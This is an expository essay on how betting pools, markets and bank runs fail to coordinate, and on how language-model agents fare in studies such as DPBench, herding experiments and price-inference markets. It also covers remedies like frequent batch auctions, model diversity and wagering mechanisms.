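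Trading costs create another exception. As the price approaches the true value, a private signal becomes less valuable, until it is worth less than the cost of trading on it. Informed traders then stop trading, so the price stops getting closer to the true value. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe models in which traders value the asset for different personal reasons, as they might with a stake in a private company. Cascades of buying and selling can then occur even though prices adjust.

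### When agents choose their own moment

Agents that are allowed to act in turn may still act simultaneously. *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models bettors who choose when to bet while a public board shows the totals so far. The pool pays every winning bet at the same final odds, so a small bettor gains nothing by betting early. An early bet can even reduce the bettor's own payout, because others may infer the information behind it and back the same horse.

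In the model, many small bettors with private information wait until the last moment to bet. If their early bets revealed which horse would win, everyone who had not yet bet would back that horse. An early bettor would then have done better to wait, because waiting would have saved those who backed a losing horse from their mistake and cost the others nothing. Early bets therefore cannot reveal anything in equilibrium, and half an hour of open betting produces the same totals as a single simultaneous move, with the same favorite-longshot bias.

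Large bettors who share the same information have the opposite incentive, to bet early. Suppose the public has staked $100 on each of two horses, there is no takeout, and two professionals both know that one horse has a 75 percent chance of winning. The more they stake on it, the lower its odds. If they bet simultaneously, each stakes about $59 and makes an average profit of $5.52. If one bets first, that bettor stakes about $81 and earns $5.82 on average, while the other stakes $52 and earns $3.75, so neither wants to go second. In every equilibrium of the model, all such bettors except possibly one bet in the first period. This could explain why a good deal of money reaches racetrack pools well before betting closes, while late bets predict the winner better.

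If the board shows bets with a delay, informed bettors bet during the final delay before closing, when they can't see one another's bets. An uncertain closing time leads some bettors to act earlier, because they may miss the race if they wait. Their bets reveal part of what they know, which brings the result closer to a rational expectations equilibrium. Charles Plott, Jörgen Wit and Winston Yang ran laboratory betting pools that closed at random times. Some participants still gambled on a later close, and some of the bias remained.

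Waiting is less attractive in a market where each order trades at the current price. A rival with similar information may move the price first, so competition tends to make informed traders act quickly. When the price is fixed, agents may delay and then rush. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model in which nobody knows how good the others' information is, and agents with better information have less to gain by waiting. Everyone waits until the best-informed agent acts, and then all the others copy it immediately, so the group uses only one signal despite the delay.

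### Betting in turn in the laboratory

In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007) removed the choice of timing by assigning each bettor a turn. Groups of eight people played twenty rounds. In each round, one of two equally likely colors won, and each person received a private signal that was right 75 percent of the time. They then bet one unit each in random order, seeing the current odds and all earlier bets.

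The experiment had three treatments. In the first, people only placed bets. In the second, eight observers stated how likely they thought each color was to win while a separate group placed the bets. In the third, the bettors stated these probabilities in every period. The experimenters kept all the statements private and paid for accuracy.

| | Bets only | Observers state beliefs | Bettors state beliefs |
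|---|---|---|---|
| Pools in which the favorite was clearly too cheap | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| Average gap between final market probability and Bayes' rule | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Share of usable information that reached the odds | 50% | 53% | 68% |
| Bets against both the bettor's signal and the favorite, when possible | 11% | 11% | 3% |

By the end of every round, one color had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, according to Bayes' rule. The first row gives the number of pools in which this color's market probability was 0.75 or less. The third row places the odds on a scale from those expected under random betting to those that would have resulted if each bettor had seen all the earlier signals.

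Taking turns did not by itself remove the bias. If eight people had all bet at once on whatever their own signals favored, about 60 percent of pools with a clear favorite would have passed the same test for bias. The bettors in the first two treatments did no better than that, although the comparison is rough because the experiment used only twenty sets of signals. The experiment also had no treatment with simultaneous bets, so it cannot show directly what taking turns changed.

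Asking bettors for their beliefs helped, even though nobody else saw the answers. The abstract of the 2007 paper describes the bias as absent in the third treatment, but 44 percent of pools showed a clear bias. The published version, *Information aggregation and belief elicitation in experimental parimutuel betting markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2012), concludes only that stating beliefs reduces the bias. One plausible reason is that it drew attention away from the longshot's large payout and towards its poor chance of winning. Bettors also became more willing to follow earlier bets, both when that made sense and when it did not.

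An operator could easily ask AI agents for a probability before each bet, but this is unlikely to help much. The agents in Begin and colleagues' prediction market already stated their confidence, and it bore little relation to their accuracy.

### Runs when agents can wait

With strategic complements, an early move can reassure others as well as inform them. In the earlier example, two agents hold money in a fund that is sound if neither withdraws. If the first agent could visibly commit to staying, the second would stay too, because it would earn 1 by staying and nothing by leaving. Knowing this, the first would stay, and there would be no run.

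Real depositors cannot easily commit to staying, because someone who stays today can leave tomorrow, but a withdrawal is visible and hard to reverse. Acting in turn is therefore better suited to projects that need many investors, where the helpful action is investing and an investment is binding.

Amil Dasgupta studied such a project in 2007 using a global game in which agents can invest early or wait. Those who wait receive better private information but earn less if they then invest. When private signals are very accurate, the option to wait reduces coordination failure compared with a game in which everyone must choose at once. Confident agents invest early for the higher return, and more doubtful ones can join later without having to guess what everyone will do. Early investment must pay more than late investment, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to go first.

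Repeated opportunities to attack have less reliable effects. In another 2007 paper, George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan let agents attack a currency peg or other regime in many periods. If a peg falls whenever the share of agents attacking exceeds its strength, then after it survives an attack by 40 percent of agents, everyone knows its strength is at least 0.4. This discourages another attack until new information arrives. Quiet periods can therefore alternate with periods in which a large attack is possible, even if the peg's strength never changes. The repeated game can also have several equilibria where the one-period game had only one, so knowing the peg's strength may not be enough to predict when an attack will come.

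In Fu and colleagues' simulation, most banks failed even though the language-model depositors had time to wait. Depositors could withdraw in any round but could not commit to keeping their money in.

### Language models at the dining table

A February 2026 benchmark is the source of news reports that language models fail when they act simultaneously but cope when they take turns. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. The puzzle tests resource sharing and has no uncertain state for private signals to reveal.

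The table shows how often groups deadlocked in twenty trials per condition.

| Group | Acting simultaneously | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.2 agents | 95% | 0% |
| Three GPT-5.2 agents with messages | 100% | 10% |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | 25% | 0% |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents with messages | 65% | 0% |
| Five Claude Opus 4.5 agents | 55% | 60% |
| Five Grok 4.1 agents | 70% | 25% |

The widely repeated figure of over 95 percent therefore comes from a single condition, in which three GPT-5.2 agents could exchange messages. In one trial without messages, all three reasoned that a consistent order would help, and each reached for its right fork. Messages helped little because they arrived one step late and agents often did not do what they had announced.

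Taking turns helped GPT-5.2 a great deal and Grok somewhat, but it did not help Claude. Deadlock is still possible with turns because each philosopher's right fork is a different fork, so all five can pick one up in turn. To avoid this, the last agent has to notice that its neighbor's fork is already gone and hold back, or someone has to put a fork down. In a revised version of the paper, Hasan and BusiReddyGari trace Claude's failures to excessive waiting. About 36 percent of its actions were waits, compared with 11 percent for Google's Gemini. Many of these trials ran out of time without reaching the classic deadlock, but the benchmark counts both as failures.

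The revised version also shows that agents can avoid deadlock without taking turns. Five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90 percent of simultaneous trials, compared with 13 percent for agents that moved at random. The Gemini agents' rate fell to zero when an extra paragraph in the prompt told them to pick up forks in an order that depended on whether their seat number was odd or even. Three rounds of messages before acting also eliminated deadlock, but required four to five times as many model calls. The agents needed some difference between them, and taking turns is one way to provide it.

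In a follow-up study from June, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five agents each took one turn per round in a shuffled order, and newer models still deadlocked. Groups of Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 agents deadlocked in 10 percent of trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Mistral-Small 24B agents deadlocked in only 17 percent of trials but never ate a meal. The tools and prompts differed from those in the first benchmark, so the results do not show that GPT-5.4 is worse at this than GPT-5.2.

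### Language models that follow the count

Models that make good use of earlier choices may rely on them too much. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which of those to recommend. Some agents chose with no information about the others. The rest acted in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had received. Each version of this display was tested in eight separate populations.

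For all 13 models, when the list put the most recommended songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. Recommendations moved about four times as far from independent judgment as they had in an earlier experiment with people. In that experiment, popularity came closer to independent judgment over time in 15 of 16 populations, but it did not consistently do so among the language models. Reasoning models were generally less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

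These comparisons are limited because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the models read lyrics. Songs also have no correct ranking, and the agents had tastes instead of signals about a true state. The experiment shows that models respond strongly to a visible count, but not that they would discard good private evidence about a price.

An operator may at least be able to measure the risk in advance. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of how an agent's decision to share a post depended on how many of its contacts had already shared it. The researchers could use those measurements to predict whether a cascade would spread through a whole simulated network. They could not do so with measurements that ignored how many contacts had shared the post.

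### The case for acting simultaneously

When agents must act in strict turns, they compete to go first. This is why the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment flooded the system with requests, and trading firms do something similar at great expense. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a firm that is a thousandth of a second faster can take the whole profit from a piece of public news.

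Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that this race is a flaw in the market's design. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share at $100, and public news raises its value to $101. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to accept it. The exchange handles the ten messages one by one, so the firm is first only a tenth of the time and loses an average of 90 cents. To cover such losses, it must offer ordinary investors worse prices. The rivals had no better information or judgment than the firm, and would have gained nothing if the exchange had treated all ten messages as simultaneous.

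Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between the E-mini and SPY, the same two products whose prices diverged in the 2010 crash. As firms competed to trade faster between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the average profit from each gap hardly changed.

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. The firm in the example has time to cancel unless the news arrives at the very end of the interval. If it doesn't cancel, its rivals have to outbid one another, which drives the price towards $101.

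Agents in a batch auction move simultaneously, but the auction avoids the main defect of the betting pool because every order can name a limit price. Limit prices allowed the double auction that Reny and Perry analysed to approach rational expectations. Simultaneous choice distorts prices less when agents can make their choices conditional on the result.

Language-model agents would need a much longer interval between auctions to compete on equal terms. An agent that reasons for forty seconds is too slow for auctions held every tenth of a second, just as it is too slow for a continuous market. Longer intervals would give it time, but they would also make everyone wait to trade and put all the orders provoked by a false headline into one auction. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, spreading 400 agents' decisions over different intervals prevented most crashes. A batch auction would bring the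 agents' sales back together, although it would also give buyers time to arrive and let sellers set a minimum price.

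## Publishing totals and positions

Agents that act simultaneously cannot see the total of one another's choices, so an obvious remedy is to publish that total. A racetrack can display the money staked so far, a bar can post last week's attendance, and a regulator can report what traders hold. These figures can help bettors reach a better price, but they can also make crowd sizes swing more widely or give investors a reason to pull out.

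### Betting pools with the odds on display

In *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, Plott, Wit and Yang (2003) tested whether people learn from odds they can watch while they bet. In the harder of two settings, one of six equally likely outcomes, each labeled with a letter, was true. Each bettor privately drew three balls, with replacement, from an urn containing five balls marked with the true outcome's letter and two marked with each of the others. A bettor who drew the same letter three times could be 76 percent sure of that outcome, while one who drew three different letters could be no more than 24 percent sure of any outcome.

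In the simpler setting, the odds came closest to a rational expectations equilibrium. In the harder setting, a model in which bettors used only their own signals predicted the odds better. Bluffing and waiting reduced what bettors could learn from the board.

The original data are lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, repeated the harder setting with 109 students. They measured how much probability would have to move from one outcome to another for the odds to match what all the signals implied together. The average was 0.50, compared with 0.52 if everyone had followed only their own signals. This improvement is very small, though Kálovcová and Ortmann count it as evidence that the pools combined information. The most accurate single bettor's belief was closer, at 0.38, but nobody could have known in advance which bettor that would be.

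The students did take the odds into account. They put about a third of their money on outcomes that their own signals gave them no reason to back, and their bets followed the odds more closely than they followed their signals. This kind of learning may not show up in the totals. Suppose one bettor has a signal for A and another has an equally good signal for B. The money splits evenly whether each backs their own favorite or they learn from each other and each divides their stake.

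People who follow the odds have a reason to wait. In pilot sessions, some students waited until just before the close and then bet everything on the favorite. This was profitable, but it kept their own signals out of the odds.

Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007), in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, tried two changes to the rules. In the first, the price of a ticket rose from 90 to 210 francs, an experimental currency, over the two minutes of betting, while every winning ticket paid the same. A bettor with two matching letters can be 49 percent sure of the outcome and gets an average of 5.4 winning tickets per 1,000 francs by betting at once. Waiting until the end would yield only 4.8, even if the odds had revealed the winner by then. A bettor with three different letters gets an average of 2.6 by betting at once and may do better to wait. The rising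 price therefore encourages better-informed people to bet first, when others can still learn from their bets.

The second change was to repeat the round. After the betting closed, the experimenters published the final odds but not the winner, and everyone bet again on the same signals for a separate pot.

The rising price made the odds more accurate, and the second round improved them further. The favorite-longshot bias disappeared, so Axelrod and colleagues conclude that it had come from bets placed before the odds settled, not from people's psychology. However, the earlier pools had also closed at random times, while these closed at a fixed time, which may explain part of the difference. AI agents could repeat a round with little effort, but an agent that bets honestly in the first round helps its rivals in the second, so agents would still have some reason to bluff.

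### What AI traders learn from prices

A market price also summarizes the orders so far. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can infer what other traders know from the price. Three agents took turns trading a contract that would be worth either 1 or 0, with an automated market maker setting the price. The agents saw all earlier trades, and their combined information was always enough to determine the contract's value.

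In the easiest version, each agent knew whether one of three facts was true, and the contract paid if at least two were. All three were true. The first agent knows its fact is true, so it should set the price at 0.75. If its fact were false, it would choose 0.25. The second agent can therefore infer from the price that the first agent's fact is true, combine that with its own, and raise the price to 1.

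In the hardest version, each agent knew two of the three facts, and the contract paid only if exactly two were true. All three were true again, so the contract was worthless. The first agent sees two true facts and sets the price at 0.5, because the remaining fact could go either way. The second agent is in the same position and leaves the price alone. The third agent can work out the answer only by asking what would have happened if the fact it cannot see were false:

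- The second agent would have seen one true fact and one false one.
- It would have known that the first agent had not seen two false facts, because the first agent would then have set the price at 0.
- It would have concluded that exactly two facts were true and raised the price to 1.

Since the second agent did not do this, the unseen fact must be true.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often the final price was within 0.10 of the contract's true value.

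| Version | Contract pays if | Median price of the correct outcome, all January teams | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are true, but one is false | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true, and they are | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true, but all three are | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

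In the medium version, the last agent to trade knew the false fact, which was enough to show that the contract was worthless, so it could get a perfect score without learning anything from the others. The easy version is a better test of whether agents can read prices, and the April models usually passed it.

In the very hard version, two-thirds of the April markets ended close to 0.5. An agent that ignored earlier trades would choose the same price, because its own two facts leave the odds even. The stronger models did make fewer confident mistakes. The share of markets that ended within 0.10 of the wrong answer fell from 30 percent across all January teams to 10 percent in April. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

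Neither adding rounds of trading nor letting the agents post public comments had a detectable effect on accuracy. Three honest comments would have been enough to determine the answer in any of these markets, but the agents were competing for profit and often withheld their signals. The third and last agent to trade did best, making about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100.

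These agents had an easier task than agents that move simultaneously, since they saw every trade before acting. Their facts were also certain, and everyone knew who had been told what. Real signals are noisier, so agents of similar ability would probably learn less from a published price.

### A crowd that reacts to last week's count

Publishing a total can make crowding worse if everyone responds to it in the same way. Suppose 100 agents share a bar with room for 60, and each goes if last week's published attendance was below 60. If 50 went last week, all 100 go this week. They then see a figure of 100, so nobody goes the week after. Attendance keeps alternating between 100 and 0, even though each published figure is correct for the previous week.

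The swings shrink if fewer agents use the figure. If 50 agents always go, 30 never go, and only 20 follow the rule, attendance alternates between 70 and 50. The bar is still too full every other week, but by 10 agents instead of 40.

A rule with randomness does better. Suppose 20 agents went last week, which leaves room for 40 of the 80 who stayed at home. If the original 20 return and each of the other 80 goes with probability 1/2, attendance will average 60, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If 64 turn up, each of them can stay at home the following week with probability 4/64. Attendance then averages 60 again, with a standard deviation of 1.9. However, an agent that always goes would benefit when others stay at home, so selfish agents may not follow the rule.

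*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see each other's past choices as well as total attendance. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, played a bar game for 20 rounds. Agents that went to the bar earned 10 each if at most six went and lost 2 each otherwise, while those that stayed home earned 1 each. After each round, every agent learned the attendance. The researchers also added links that each let one agent see another's past choices. Group welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs, with later rounds counting slightly less.

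| Links, out of a possible 90 | Group welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 192 |
| 25 | 196 |
| 70 | 154 |
| 90 | 125 |

Welfare would have been about 821 if exactly six agents had gone every round, and 128 if everyone had always stayed at home. The group therefore fell far short of a good result when agents knew past attendance, and did no better than if everyone had stayed at home when they also saw each other's individual choices. Selfish agents would also average 128 in the equilibrium where all use the same random strategy, because going must then be worth exactly as much as staying at home.

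Ilami and Heydari attribute the decline to agents reacting more strongly to what others had done, which can synchronize their choices. In a different game, where the agents' guesses had to add up to a hidden number, full visibility cut the group's error by about a third. So the same information can help agents that share a goal and hurt agents that compete for space.

The bar experiment does not show whether publishing attendance helps, because every group received that figure. It also used only one small model, whose prompt described going as usually the better choice.

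### Public signals and runs

In a run, public information matters mainly because it helps agents predict one another. In Anand and colleagues' mutual fund, investors with accurate private signals run if the fundamental is below about 0.57. When everyone knows the fundamental, a run and no run are both equilibria between 0.50 and 0.76. Publishing the fundamental might therefore prevent a run on a fund at 0.55, but it might also cause one on a fund at 0.70, where investors with only private signals would have stayed. Among a thousand funds with fundamentals spread evenly from 0 to 1, publication could save about 72 and would expose about 190 others to a possible run.

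A public signal does not have to be exact to have this effect. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, use a game in which a currency peg falls if the share of agents attacking it exceeds its strength. Each agent sees a private signal of that strength with an error of standard deviation σₓ, and everyone sees a public signal with an error of standard deviation σ_z. The game is certain to have only one equilibrium if

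σₓ ≤ √(2π) × σ_z², or about 2.5σ_z².

The public error must be at least 0.20 if the private error is 0.1, but only at least 0.063 if the private error is 0.01. When private signals are more accurate, agents rely less on the public one, so it is harder for them to predict what the others will do.

Suppose both errors are 0.1, an attack costs half of what success earns, and the public signal puts the peg's strength at 0.5. The private error is then four times the limit. The same public signal is consistent with an equilibrium in which a massive attack breaks the peg at practically any strength below 1, and with another in which almost no one attacks and the peg survives at practically any strength above 0.

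That condition treats the accuracy of the public signal as fixed, but market prices become more accurate when traders know more. In Angeletos and Werning's model, agents first trade an asset whose value depends on the peg's strength and then decide whether to attack. Better-informed agents trade more heavily on their signals, so halving the private error cuts the error in the price to a quarter. The condition for a single equilibrium allows the public error to fall only by a factor of about 1.4. Making agents better informed therefore eventually brings back several equilibria, whereas it leads to a single equilibrium when the public signal's accuracy is fixed.

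A published count of how many agents are attacking can also bring back several equilibria, if either the count or the private signals are accurate enough. For a bank, this would be a live count of withdrawals. But the result depends on how the information reaches the public. If the price reflects the peg's strength only loosely, it may never be accurate enough to have this effect.

Several equilibria make the outcome harder to predict, but not necessarily worse. The theory does not determine which equilibrium AI agents would choose. Yang's Q-learning speculators chose thresholds that varied more between sessions when they shared a noisy signal, and Anand and colleagues' language-model investors disagreed with one another when the fundamental was public.

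### When everyone relies on the same figure

Public information can also do harm in games with only one equilibrium. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) describe agents who each choose a number, such as an estimate of a share's value. Each wants to be close to both the true value and the others' choices. The contest to match others is zero-sum, so the group benefits only from accuracy.

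Each agent has a private estimate and also sees a public one. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If α is the precision of the public estimate, β is the precision of a private one and r is the importance of matching others, agents give the public estimate a weight of

α ÷ [α + (1 − r)β].

Agents' estimates are most accurate when they give the public estimate a weight of α ÷ (α + β). They give it more weight than this because they know everyone else has seen it too. The table uses an r of 0.75 and private estimates with a typical error of $10.

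| Typical error of public estimate | Weight agents give it | Most accurate weight | Typical error of agents' choices | Error with the most accurate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | – | – | $10.0 | $10.0 |
| $40 | 20% | 6% | $11.3 | $9.7 |
| $20 | 50% | 20% | $11.2 | $8.9 |
| $14 | 67% | 34% | $10.0 | $8.1 |
| $10 | 80% | 50% | $8.2 | $7.1 |
| $5 | 94% | 80% | $4.7 | $4.5 |

A public estimate with an error of $20 makes the agents less accurate, even though it contains useful information and they are perfectly rational. This happens because each agent wants to be near the others as well as accurate.

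Svensson (2005), in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result favors transparency because public information is harmful only in very special circumstances. The model's formulas support this. Making the public estimate more precise reduces accuracy only if α is less than (1 − r)(2r − 1)β, which is never more than β/8. For this to happen, the public error must be at least 2.8 times the private one. Svensson also points out that a public estimate at least as precise as a private one always leaves the group better off than having no public estimate. Morris, Shin and Tong responded in *Social Value of Public Information*, welcoming his comment for opening a debate about how large the effect is in practice.

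Most official statistics are probably more accurate than one trader's private estimate, so they fall outside the harmful range. A stale report of traders' positions might fall within it, especially if AI agents become good at estimating those positions on their own. The theory assumes that agents' private errors are independent, but copies of one model share many of them, so they would lose less by neglecting their private estimates in favor of the public figure.

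Publishing even an accurate figure can make the total more volatile. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found that agents respond more strongly to public information when their actions are strategic complements, so any error in that information shifts their actions in the same direction.

### What position reports reveal

Financial regulators already publish some totals. The CFTC's weekly Commitments of Traders report shows how many contracts each type of trader holds in the larger American futures markets, and the share of contracts held by the four and eight largest traders. Several rules cover short positions.

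| Report | What the public sees | Usual delay | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of Traders | Totals for each type of trader | Three days | Each large trader's positions, daily |
| American short-interest reports | Total for each share, twice a month | Seven business days | Totals from each brokerage firm |
| European Union short-position rules | Names and positions of holders above 0.5% of a company's shares | One trading day | Holders above 0.1% |

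None of these would have given traders much warning of the two episodes described earlier. The flash crash of 2010 happened on a Thursday, and the next day's Commitments of Traders report described positions as of that Tuesday. A more timely report would still have shown only what traders held, not that one of them was about to sell 75,000 contracts.

Large American fund managers also have to list their shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The lists for June 2007 were due on August 14, the week after the computer-driven funds suffered their losses. They left out short positions and borrowing, which managers would have needed to know about to judge how fragile the market was.

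Other traders can use faster and more detailed reports against the traders they describe. If rivals know that a fund has a large short position, they can buy the share to push up its price and force the fund to buy it back at a loss. In January 2021, published figures showed that short positions in the retailer GameStop exceeded the number of shares available to trade. This encouraged small investors to buy, and some of the funds betting against the company lost heavily. European funds that want to avoid attention can keep their positions just below 0.5 percent, which makes the public record less complete. Britain legislated in 2025 to replace named disclosures with anonymous totals for each company.

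Publishing less often can make a figure more reliable. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were causing unnecessary swings in financial markets. But a quarterly figure is of little use to agents that trade every morning.

Existing reports also group traders by type of business, so they would not show that a thousand AI agent accounts run on the same model. The average Robinhood agent account is far too small to appear individually in these reports. A brokerage could add up its agents' positions by stock and by model. It could even count the standing instructions to sell at a given price, but publishing those counts would show others how far to push the price to trigger the sales.

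When agents respond to published totals, others have a reason to distort those totals. A bluff in a betting pool costs the bettor money if the bet cannot be withdrawn, while a spoofer in a futures market can cancel an order before anyone accepts it. Totals of completed trades or binding bets are therefore harder to fake than totals of orders or stated intentions.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, model deliberate distortion in a game like an attack on a currency peg. A regime and its opponent can each pay to shift the signals that citizens receive, and citizens take those signals at face value. When the regime is close to falling, it spends nothing on propaganda because surviving would be worth little to it, while its opponent still has much to gain. The opponent also spends more when the signals are more precise, because citizens then rely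 on them more. The assumption that citizens suspect nothing is strong for people, but the trading agents in Ross and colleagues' simulation largely followed the misleading commentary they received.

### Reporting to a supervisor only

A regulator that keeps position data to itself can look for crowded trades without exposing the traders or giving everyone the same signal to act on. James and Lawler (2007) extended Morris and Shin's model to let a central bank use its information to adjust policy directly, and found that publishing the information is then always undesirable. The bank benefits from what it knows without drawing agents away from their private estimates. This result depends on the bank acting effectively, which is less certain for a regulator facing a crash that lasts half an hour.

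Secrecy also removes the main benefit of disclosure in a betting pool, because bettors cannot use totals that only a regulator sees to correct the odds. Similarly, drivers cannot avoid a congested road if nobody tells them about it. When a run is possible, the regulator's actions can reveal what it knows. If it suddenly restricts withdrawals from one fund, investors in similar funds may conclude that theirs are in trouble too.

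A regulator could also share a total privately with the firms it concerns. Before August 2007, it could have told each fund manager how much borrowed money was in portfolios like theirs, without naming the other funds. That would have been most useful while the funds were still building their positions. Once losses had begun, the same warning would have given every manager a reason to sell before the others did.

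## Varied models, trading pauses and central allocation

Operators and regulators can also try to prevent coordination failures without changing the order of moves or the published information. They can make the agents less alike, give more weight to better-informed agents, pause trading, charge for scarce places, or let one agent make the whole decision. These remedies address different failures, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

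### Varying the models or the selling rules

An investment platform could give each of a million clients a separate agent, with all the agents running on one model and following the same rules about when to sell. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated such clients to find out which of these similarities would cause a market-wide sell-off.

The simulated agents trade 20 large American stocks using programmed rules, not language models. Each agent's view of a stock has a part common to all models, a part specific to its model's provider and a part specific to the client. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices swing more widely. Thirty percent have a loss limit, which halves their shareholdings after a 15 percent loss. Kohli measures the tail loss, a five-day fall in the whole market so large that the agents' own trading causes a bigger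 one only 1 percent of the time. When agents held 5 percent of the market, the tail loss was about 1.4 percent.

The table shows the results when Kohli changed one feature at a time, with a margin of error after each figure. Client welfare is the yearly return after costs, adjusted for risk.

| Change | Tail loss | Client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
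| Views that depend mostly on the client | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Cap on agents' trading once it reaches 20% of volume | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Spread trades, different settings and cap combined | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

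Using models from different providers did not help because an agent that likes one stock usually buys it by selling another, so shared views move stocks relative to one another more than they move the whole market. The selling rules make agents sell everything at once. Private randomness can spread agents out in a crowding game, but here it kept changing the agents' views, which kept them trading. The strongest noise raised turnover from about once a year to eleven times a year.

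The most effective way to reduce tail losses depends on the rule that makes agents sell. When every agent had a volatility target, giving agents different settings cut the tail loss by 65 percent and slower trading cut it by 19 percent. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34 percent and different settings made no clear difference. All agents see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, whereas slower selling after a loss pushes fewer other agents past their loss limits.

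Varying the providers limited the damage when one failed. Kohli gave the clients of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of agents and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. When the false view reached every provider's clients, the market fell by about 1.2 percent whether or not one provider dominated. Kohli also recommends model diversity against crowding in individual stocks, but the results only weakly support this. Ten equal providers barely changed the largest moves in single stocks and reduced the moves of stocks relative to one another by 5 percent at most. More personal views reduced those relative moves by 10 to 15 percent, and the combination of spread trades, different settings and a cap reduced them by 24 percent.

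### A fragility measure and its calibration

Kohli also proposes an index that a regulator could calculate from agents' combined orders and public prices:

fragility = price impact × market volatility × √(variability of net orders) ÷ (1 − feedback).

Net orders are the agents' purchases minus their sales, as a share of daily trading. If these orders vary four times as much, the index doubles. Feedback measures how much falling prices make agents sell and how much those sales lower prices further.

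In 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, Kohli calculated the index over two and a half years and used it to predict the tail loss over the next two and a half. The index explained 56 percent of the variation in tail loss among markets not used to fit the forecast. The agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, and the concentration of providers explained none. Leaving out the feedback term made no difference. The index and most of the simulation use the same rule for how orders move prices, so this test is favorable to the index.

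The calibration does not support precise conclusions about real markets. The stock returns are real data from 1990 to 2022, but the provider shares come from general chatbot use rather than investment advice. The correlation between models comes from the seven models that Ross and colleagues tested. Kohli had to assume how many clients would use each selling rule, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Agents that held 5 percent of the American stock market would control trillions of dollars, compared with about $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts. The simulation also has no rival traders who might buy from the agents or sell ahead of them.

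The design also separates an agent's views from its selling rules, but a language model might decide on its own to sell everything, as those in Wang and Saxena's study often did after a false headline. Similar views could then cause a market-wide fall. The combined remedy still cut the tail loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions, so it is worth testing on real trading agents. I put much less weight on Kohli's estimate that agents holding 10 percent of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points.

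### Paying agents to stake on their forecasts

Mispricing calls for a different remedy, because well-informed agents count for too little in the total. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a scheme in which each agent submits a forecast and a stake without seeing the others'. The operator averages the forecasts, using the stakes as weights. Once the outcome is known, and with the settings from the experiments, each agent receives

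stake × (own score − others' score − ½ × stake).

With two possible outcomes, an agent's score is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The other agents' collective score is either the stake-weighted average of their scores or the score of their combined forecast. The agent's own forecast affects only its own score, so it does best by reporting its true belief.

The most profitable stake equals the amount by which an agent expects to outscore the others. Suppose an agent thinks an outcome is 80 percent likely and everyone else says 50 percent. The agent expects to score 0.84, while the others will score 0.75 whatever happens, so it stakes 0.09. It gains about 0.015 if the outcome happens and loses about 0.039 if it doesn't, for an average profit of 0.004. An agent that expects to score below the others stakes nothing.

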